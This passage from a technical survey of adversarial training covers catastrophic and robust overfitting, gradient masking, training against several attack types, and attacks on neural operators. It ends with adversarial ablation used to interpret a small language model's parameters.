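Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run epoch by epoch. For about the first twenty epochs, the one-step attack was a good substitute for PGD, which takes more compute. The average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times that under the one-step attack. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only the one-step attack used in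 training would have seen its success rate, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier gets wrong, fall from 56.5% to 13.3%.

### Why one step misses the worst point

The one-step attack treats the loss as linear. If the gradient is the same across all allowed changes to the image, the most damaging change pushes every pixel to its limit, and one step finds it exactly. If the loss curves, the step can overshoot the most damaging change.

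Take a picture with a single pixel, which the attacker may change by any δ from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \sin(\pi\delta)$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and increasing, so the one-step attack moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 again. A multi-step attack that moves 0.25 at a time reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 2. Training on the one-step attack penalises only the loss at δ = 1, so a network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface without becoming any harder to fool.

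Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment. They compute the gradient of the loss at a picture x and at a randomly altered copy of it, and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the limits. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout, and a value near 0 means the gradient at the picture gives almost no information about the gradient nearby. In their run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch as the collapse.

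Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a very small network, which had a single layer of four filters (small patterns that the network matches against each part of a picture). One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

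The bending also explains the effect of the random start. Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing a ten-step attack to change every pixel by the maximum allowed, as a one-step attack does. Training on these less varied attacks gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training. They argue instead that a random start makes the total change to the picture smaller on average, and a straight line fits a curve better over a short distance. In their tests, a one-step attack without a random start, using a step of 7/255, worked about as well as one with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

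A random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the collapse moved from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the random start helps because it lets training recover after a collapse. One-step training without a random start also recovered from several collapses when the experimenters switched to PGD after each one for a few batches (the small groups of pictures used for each update).

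Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain one-step training.

### Recent work on causes and warning signs

One warning sign is an attack that lowers the loss. In the one-pixel example, a slightly sharper bend would have left the loss at δ = 1 below its starting value. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these cases abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. Counting them requires only the loss on each picture before and after the training attack, but they wouldn't show up in the average loss while they were rare.

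Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, timed the collapse more precisely. In a run logged once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive entries. Pan then repeated the training, saving checkpoints as often as every 25 batches, and found that the main drop took about 75 batches. It followed a warning period of 200 to 300 batches, in which the direction of the training attack gradually diverged from that of a PGD attack on the same images, with the cosine between them falling from 0.79 to 0.32. None of the quantities Pan recorded once per epoch gave a reliable warning.

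The collapse also affected some pictures earlier than others. Of the pictures that the classifier at first labelled correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median picture. The pictures that failed early tended to be those where the correct label had outscored the other labels by the smallest margin. Pictures failed in a similar order in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two runs.

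Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so there is almost no gradient to pull them back. He compared the current weights with a running average of past weights, which kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones raised or lowered the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness.

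Those figures may make the loss look less informative than it is. Pan trained with label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong labels and so keeps the loss well above zero. At his setting, under a common version of the formula, the lowest possible loss for ten classes is about 1.44, and random guessing gives a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a swing of 7.5% either way could cover about a third of that range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the one-step attack doubled during the collapse, a change that is easy to notice but looks like an improvement.

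Two other papers describe what the network learns or loses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as a kind of backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model respond to a particular trigger in its input. It suggests that the network overfits to the pattern the training attack leaves in an image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface, and neither by itself shows which change comes first.

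A check that takes little compute catches most collapses. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. A weaker attack can miss the collapse. After the collapse in Pan's run, accuracy rose to 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel by only 6/255 when the limit was 8/255.

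Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best. In one run, the reset came in time, and the classifier's final accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 50.61%. With the same random seed but a ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.94%. The remedy works on Pan's modified form of one-step training but not on the plain version, in which the average drifts too. He tested it on only four CIFAR-10 runs and notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

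### A measure of whether the attack has finished

Gradient alignment describes the loss surface around a picture. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure for each individual attack, the first-order stationary condition. It estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss if the gradient at the attacked picture held everywhere within the limits:

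$$c(x^k) = \max_{x\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \big\langle x - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big\rangle = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \big\langle x^k - x^0,\; g\big\rangle$$

In the formula, $x^0$ is the original picture, $x^k$ is the attacked picture, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of pictures within the limits, and $g$ is the gradient at $x^k$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two terms pixel by pixel and adding the products, and $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The result is never negative, and zero means that, according to the gradient, no change within the limits would improve the attack.

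Suppose a picture has two pixels, the limit is 8 brightness levels, and the gradient is 0.03 for the first pixel and −0.01 for the second. The first term is 8 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.32. If the attack raises both pixels by 8, the second term is 8 × 0.03 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.16, so c = 0.16. The attack moved the second pixel in the wrong direction, and moving it 16 levels to the opposite limit would add about 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 to the loss. If the attack instead raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8, c = 0.

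On the one-pixel curve, c is about 6.3 at δ = 1, where the one-step attack ended, and zero at δ = 0.5, where the loss is highest. But c is also zero at δ = −0.5, where the loss is lowest, because the gradient vanishes there too. An extremely confident classifier has tiny gradients everywhere, so its c can be close to zero even after an attack that achieved nothing. For these reasons, c has to be read together with the loss.

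Wang and colleagues found that c can reveal differences that the loss distribution doesn't. They trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers on twenty-step attacks that differed only in step size. The final losses had almost the same distribution for every classifier, but the more robust classifiers had values of c closer to zero. A per-attack loss distribution can thus look normal even when the attack has not converged well. Recording c as well takes little extra compute, since it needs only a gradient at the attacked picture.

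### Strong attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues found that training attacks should not always be as strong as possible. PGD converged easily early in training, and they suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks before it had learned much about the images. When they replaced PGD with the one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final classifier was more robust.

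They then made the change gradual. In their dynamic training, PGD stops perturbing an image once c falls below a threshold. The threshold declines from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100, so the attacks grow stronger as training proceeds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use a simpler stopping rule. Their method, friendly adversarial training, ends the attack as soon as the classifier gets the picture wrong, or up to three steps later. They argue that continuing to the maximum loss pushes pictures of one class deep among those of another and makes the two classes hard to separate.

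The table compares the methods on large CIFAR-10 networks. The C&W attack optimizes a different objective from the training attacks, which use cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Twenty-step PGD | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| More PGD steps as training goes on | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic (Wang and colleagues) | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
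| Friendly, limit of 8/255 (Zhang and colleagues) | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, limit of 16/255 (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

Using weaker attacks early in training did not reduce robustness here, and friendly training at the usual limit raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by two points. The second row shows that a gain against one attack can come with a loss against another, which is one reason some developers train on several types of attack at once. The gains of three or four points need some caution, because the methods' results come from different papers and when training stops can change results by more than that.

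Friendly training also produces a useful measurement, the number of gradient computations the attack needs per picture. Zhang and colleagues found that this number rose as training went on, with small jumps when they lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and they interpreted the rise as growing robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) supports this interpretation with small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks with very different robustness had similar average loss during an attack and similarly steady loss gradients, but differed in the number of steps before the first wrong answer. However, an attack that follows misleading gradients also needs more steps, or never succeeds, so a rising count is evidence of a better defence only if the model is also harder to break with a different attack.

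### Robust overfitting

Training on a strong attack to the end brings a slower problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured error on attacked test pictures throughout. It reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. From then on, the loss on the attacked training pictures kept falling while the test error climbed to 51.4%. They called this robust overfitting, and found it on every data set they tried:

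| Data set | Limit on each pixel | Lowest test error under attack | Test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test images. A developer would have to choose the checkpoint with a separate set. Even so, the differences are large. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the best checkpoint lowered the error by 8.2 points. This brought plain PGD training to 43.2% error, matching the 43.4% published for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed to be a clear advance.

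In robust overfitting, the training attack still works but the model has fitted the training pictures too closely, while in catastrophic overfitting the attack has stopped working. A strong attack on the training pictures can distinguish the two, because accuracy under it stays high in robust overfitting and drops to about zero in catastrophic overfitting. The log therefore needs separate entries for weak and strong attacks on both training and test pictures.

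The remedies differ too. GradAlign prevents the sudden collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw test robustness decline slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs, and they concluded that the two problems are distinct. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that networks lose features shared between classes in both cases. Both claims can be true, because two failures with different triggers may damage the same features.

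### Gradient masking and tests of a failed attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to the pictures that still fool it. A collapsed one-step classifier shows gradient masking against weak attacks, and multi-step training can also produce it.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found it in TRADES, a method many researchers use as a baseline. TRADES adds the usual loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the unaltered and attacked pictures. A setting called β controls the penalty's weight. A multi-step attack looks for the change to the picture that makes this difference largest.

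Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, photographs in a hundred classes, and compared two runs that differed only in their random seed. They tested them with ten-step PGD, with Square (an attack that uses no gradients and only tries changes and watches the output) and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes Square:

| Accuracy | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 53.63% | 55.93% |
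| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Developers commonly choose between runs by their PGD results, which here would have meant picking the run that was half as robust. The problem was common at some settings. With β at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with 128 images per update, seven of ten with 256, and none with 512. With β at 6, only one run in thirty was unstable.

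The problem was visible during training in the first-order stationary condition, c, which rose sharply even though accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly. The rise meant that attacks were ending at points where the gradient still pointed toward a stronger attack. At the same time, accuracy on attacked training images approached and briefly exceeded accuracy on unaltered ones. Some runs later recovered without intervention, with c dropping to nearly zero and accuracy on unaltered training images falling slightly. A final checkpoint can therefore be sound when earlier ones from the same run are not, or the reverse.

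Several further tests can show that an attack has failed to optimise:

- Add steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original attack had not finished. If it levels off, other attacks may still get through, as Square did in the unstable TRADES run.
- Try an attack without gradients. It has less information than PGD and should normally do no better. Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square.
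- Relax the limit. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack in that test must have missed changes that were certain to work.
- Inspect the attack's own progress. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate this with six indicators of different ways in which a gradient attack can go wrong, and a procedure for applying the matching fixes. They tried them on more than 15 models.

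Running such tests only on the validation images, which guide training decisions, may not be enough. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared. Pan knows of no measurement on the validation images that would have revealed that loss.

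## Image classifiers trained on several types of attack

The classifiers described so far were trained against one kind of attack, which makes a small change to every pixel. This training gives little protection against other kinds. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network for handwritten digits this way. It kept 91.1% accuracy under such attacks, but only 12.1% under attacks that could make large changes to a few pixels. Some developers therefore train on several types of attack at once, and so have several losses to track.

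### A separate record for each attack

Suppose a classifier trains against three attacks and has a mean loss of 0.6 under each. Later the three means are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3. Their average has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, but the third has more than doubled. An attacker who can choose between the three will use the one that causes a loss of 1.3, so the defence is weaker than before.

A separate mean for each attack still doesn't show how the losses are spread across examples. The two defenders described earlier, for instance, both had a mean of about 0.50. The table shows which quantiles distinguish a loss of 0.5 on every example from a loss of 10 on 5% of examples and almost zero on the rest. At a loss of 10, the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.005%.

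| Measure | Every example at 0.5 | 5% of examples at 10, the rest near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | about 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.5 | about 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.5 | 10 |

The median and the 90th percentile make the classifier with the serious failures look better. Only percentiles above the 95th reliably show those failures. The 95th is on the boundary, so it may or may not show them. With 1,000 test pictures, the 99th percentile depends on the worst ten, so finding rarer failures requires more pictures.

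The individual losses are also useful to keep, in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each attack. If three attacks each fool the classifier on 20% of pictures, its union accuracy, the share of pictures it gets right under every attack, is 80% when they all fool it on the same pictures and 40% when there is no overlap. Each attack's loss distribution could be the same in both cases.

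### Three limits on a change

Most of this research uses three ways of limiting how much an attacker may change a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The limits below are typical when those numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The ℓ∞ limit applies to the largest single change. At 0.03, the attacker may change every number by up to 0.03.
- The ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At 0.5, the attacker may change one number by 0.5, or all of them by 0.009.
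- The ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. At 12, the attacker may switch twelve numbers from 0 to 1, or change all of them by 0.004.

Results for each attack need to be recorded separately, even when the attacks have the same limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier only on ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD with an ℓ2 limit, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which has the same limit but uses only the network's predicted labels. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 74.7% and 81.7%, respectively. Testing with PGD alone would have favoured the first network, whose gradients were masked.

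### Trade-offs between types of attack

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. In their example, a classifier must tell class +1 from class −1 using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class. Each weak feature is random noise whose average is shifted very slightly towards the class, by an amount η.

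With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts each weak feature by 0.06 can make them all lean toward the wrong class, but it barely affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but this uses the whole limit, so the attack can't also change the weak features.

After the ℓ∞ attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the ℓ1 attack, which turns its strong feature to +1 and leaves its weak features at −1. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the average accuracy under the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

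Tramèr and Boneh note that the example is much simpler than real data and doesn't show that such conflicts are unavoidable in practice. On CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. If one network could match both, its union accuracy would be at most 66.2%. The best network they trained on both types reached 61.1%.

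### Average, worst-case and combined training

Tramèr and Boneh compared two rules for training on several attacks. With n attack operators $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the loss for a picture x with label y is one of

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta, A_i(\theta,x), y\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\, L\big(\theta, A_i(\theta,x), y\big)$$

The network trains on every attacked version of each picture under the average rule, but only on the version with the highest loss under the worst-case rule. Both rules require running every attack on every picture, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

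In practice the two rules are more similar than their definitions suggest. The average rule weights each version of a picture equally, but the gradient of cross-entropy is small when the network is already confident and right. If the versions have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, about 79% of the gradient on the correct answer's logit comes from the version with a loss of 1.3.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, saw a weakness that both rules share. Each attack runs separately from start to finish, so none can build on what another has found. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, is a single attack that chooses between the types at every step:

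1. Start from the picture as altered so far.
2. Take one step of each attack type from that point, and bring each result back within that type's own limit.
3. Compute the loss for each result and keep the one with the highest.
4. Repeat from there for a fixed number of steps, and train on the final picture.

The search may begin with a step that changes every pixel a little and continue with one that changes a few pixels a lot. The final picture always stays within at least one of the limits.

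The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 as percentages of pictures classified correctly. For each limit, they ran several attacks with ten restarts and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them.

| Training attacks | Unaltered | ℓ∞ (0.03) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
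| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst-case rule | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average rule | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

These figures are dated, but they illustrate problems that remain. The worst-case rule is meant to improve union accuracy directly, yet here it did worse than the average rule. On handwritten digits it did better, with 42.1% against 34.9%. The likely reason for these mixed results is that the training attacks found the true worst case only some of the time. In the digit experiments, nearly all the networks that Maini and colleagues trained while searching for good settings kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks, and most of the further drop came from a single gradient-free attack.

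Multi steepest descent had the best union accuracy on both data sets, with 58.4% on the digits. The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was more accurate against those attacks, and the average rule was about one point more accurate against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but multi steepest descent had the best union accuracy because it was not very weak against any type. Its union accuracy was also only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly all the pictures that failed under ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks failed under ℓ∞ attacks too. For the worst-case rule, union accuracy was 4.5 points below the lowest accuracy against any single type.

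High union accuracy doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on attacks that mix types. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks and on small rotations and shifts, and it had a union accuracy of 65.7%. When they combined a partial rotation or shift with a partial ℓ∞ change, keeping the total within one budget, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On handwritten digits it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The record should therefore list accuracy on mixed attacks in a separate column.

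### Weights that follow the hardest attack

Between the average rule and the worst-case rule lies a range of compromises, in which each attack has a weight that changes during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, set the weights by a second optimisation. Leaving out the average over examples, their objective is

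$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

where $F_i$ is the loss under attack i, K is the number of attacks, and the weights $w_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. The term with γ pulls the weights towards equality. A very large γ gives the average rule, and γ = 0 puts all the weight on the worst attack. The weights are updated by

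$$w \leftarrow \Pi\Big(w + \beta\big[F - \gamma\,(w - \tfrac{1}{K})\big]\Big)$$

where β is the step size. The operation Π subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces any negative result with zero, choosing the number so that the weights again add up to 1.

Take the losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 again, with equal weights at the start and two of the settings from the digit experiments, β = 0.02 and γ = 4. One update moves the weights from 0.333 each to 0.325, 0.325 and 0.349. If the losses stayed as they were, the weights would settle at

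$$w_i = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_i - \bar F}{\gamma}$$

where $\bar F$ is the average loss, provided that none of them reaches zero. This gives 0.233, 0.233 and 0.533. With γ = 1, the two easier attacks would end up with no weight at all, and the network would stop training on them until the gap between their losses and the worst one fell below 1.

In this formula, an attack's weight depends on how far its loss is above or below the average, not on the loss itself. Three attacks with losses of 2 each get the same weights as three with losses of 0.01 each. A weight can fall because the defence has improved against that attack, because it has become worse against another, or because the attack has stopped finding the pictures that fool the network. The weights therefore have to be read alongside the losses.

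The experiments support using the weights as a guide to relative difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with the ℓ∞ limit fixed at 0.2 and a different ℓ2 limit in each run. The ℓ2 attack received more weight as its limit increased, and for one network it dominated training at limits of 2.5 and above. They tracked the weights most closely in another task, where they built a single attack against four fixed classifiers, with a weight for each classifier. The weight of one classifier that was hard to fool rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack on it was strong enough. The order of the four classifiers by weight also matched their order by accuracy under the attack. Changes in the weights are harder to interpret in adversarial training because the classifier changes too.

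A low weight can also mean that an attack is redundant. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, 99.98% of the images from the ℓ2 attack were also within the ℓ∞ limit, and training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave a higher union accuracy (77.23%) than the weighted method (75.56%). With an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, the two attacks were about equally strong, and the weighted method reached 73.43%, compared with 72.23% for the average rule. This gain is small, so the weights may be as useful for monitoring as for training.

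### Attack types that arrive one after another

All these methods assume that the developers know every type of attack when training begins. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied what happens when new types appear later. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then introduced three more types in turn and trained for ten more epochs after each. The new types were a spatial attack, which shifts parts of the picture slightly, an ℓ∞ attack, and an attack that shifts colours.

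In the simplest version, the classifier trained only on the newest type of attack. The table shows its accuracy in per cent after each stage, including under attacks it had not yet been trained on.

| Newest attack | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Colour | Union of attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| Spatial | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
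| Colour | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

The classifier learned to resist the spatial attack and then lost almost all of that resistance. A developer who tested only the newest attack at each stage would have recorded 69.70%, 54.50%, 41.63% and 69.03%, and might have concluded that the defence was as good at the end as at the beginning. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, dropped when the spatial attack arrived and then recovered during training on ℓ∞ attacks, though that stage included no ℓ2 attacks. The table may understate the forgetting, because for each stage Dai and colleagues report the epoch with the best results on the attacks known so far.

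Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss, both in the initial training and later. For each picture, an attack searches for the allowed change that moves the classifier's logits furthest from those for the unaltered picture, and the penalty is proportional to that distance. They base the penalty on a bound that they prove. Apart from a term for sampling error, the losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the attacks can move the logits. If neither attack can move them far, robustness to one implies similar robustness to the other. The bound does not guarantee that either loss is low, since a classifier that gave every picture the same logits would satisfy it perfectly.

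Dai and colleagues also tried two ways of bringing back old attacks. One draws a single attack for each batch, choosing those with higher recent losses more often. The other applies the worst-case rule to all the attacks known so far. These are the accuracies after the last stage, with the training time for all four stages added up:

| Later training | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Colour | Average | Union | Hours |
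|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 42.26 | 2.49 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 46.01 | 19.20 | 27.9 |
| One attack drawn per batch | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 54.41 | 29.44 | 15.7 |
| One attack drawn per batch, with penalty | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.9 |
| Worst-case rule | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 57.71 | 36.02 | 26.8 |

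The penalty reduced forgetting, but bringing back old attacks helped more. The two best methods took almost the same total time; drawing attacks and applying the penalty gave the higher average accuracy, while the worst-case rule gave the higher union accuracy. Training from scratch on all four attacks with the worst-case rule gave a slightly better union accuracy, 37.44%, but took 61 hours and had an average of only 54.18%. On the two other data sets, training from scratch did better than the step-by-step approach.

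Update time also matters to someone who has to repair a classifier already in use. The last update took 8.5 hours with the worst-case rule, while drawing one attack per batch took 2.3 hours without the penalty and 3.4 hours with it. The penalty also helped against attacks that the classifier had not been trained on. After the first stage, when the spatial attack was still held out, accuracy under it was 48.23% with the penalty and 2.08% without.

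### A best worst case with poor results elsewhere

A recent example from outside image classification shows how much the worst case can differ from the other results. Neural operators are networks that approximate the output of the numerical solvers engineers use for physical equations, but run much faster. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, attacked networks that predict how a fluid seeps through a porous material. The input is a map of two kinds of material, and the attacker may switch up to 437 cells from one kind to the other. Changing the map also changes the correct answer, so Sun recomputed it with the solver for every attacked map.

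The attacks maximise different quantities. One maximises the change in the network's output, another the output's distance from the solver's answer for the original map, and a third the violation of the physical equation. The strongest, the full solver attack, uses the gradients of both the network and the solver to maximise the gap between their outputs on the altered map. Sun tested eight networks against eight attacks on the same 20 maps. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the networks in units of $10^{-7}$, where lower is better.

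| Network trained on | Unaltered maps | Output-change attack | Fixed-answer attack | Equation attack | Full solver attack | Average of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.625 | 0.838 | 0.672 | 0.933 | 7.381 | 1.67 |
| Output-change attack | 0.258 | 0.247 | 0.308 | 0.549 | 3.341 | 0.72 |
| Fixed-answer attack | 0.270 | 0.327 | 0.309 | 0.389 | 3.066 | 0.68 |
| Full solver attack | 0.639 | 1.212 | 1.406 | 0.739 | 2.741 | 1.47 |

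The full solver attack did the most damage to every network, and the network trained on it had the lowest worst-case error of all eight. But that network had the highest error under six of the eight attacks and on unaltered maps. Compared with the network trained on the fixed-answer attack, its worst error was 11% lower and its average error was more than twice as high. Someone who expects the strongest attack might accept that tradeoff, but someone who mostly expects ordinary maps would not. The 11% advantage is less certain than the large differences in the other columns because there were only 20 maps.

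The conflict did not appear in Sun's tests on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion. The network with the lowest error under all seven attacks was the one trained on random changes, with answers recomputed by the solver, when the inputs were like those in training, and the one trained on the full solver attack when the inputs were of a different kind. A table comparing defences across attacks therefore needs to be labelled with the inputs it covers, because the best defence here depended on them.

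## A language model decomposed under adversarial ablation

Attacks can also change a model's internal workings instead of its input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used such attacks to study how a small language model computes its predictions. They split its weights into thousands of simple parts and trained a second network to identify which parts the model needs for each piece of text. An attacker then tried to change the model's output by ablating (removing) only parts that the second network had labelled unnecessary. If the output changed a lot, the second network was wrong. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition.

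### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of the model's weight matrices, which contain 28 million of its 67 million parameters. They approximated each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called parts. Each part detects one pattern in the signals entering the matrix and adds one fixed pattern to the signals leaving it. The decomposition started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, the second network classified 205 of them as necessary at each token (a word or piece of a word).

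The other parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Suppose part A adds 3 to a word's score and part B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only B raises the score by 3, so the model needs both. The rule also excludes a kind of decomposition that explains nothing about how the model works. If the only test were to remove all the unnecessary parts together, a decomposition could pass by having a separate part for every training text, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text.

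The second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses a setting r between 0 and 1, and the part then runs at strength

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

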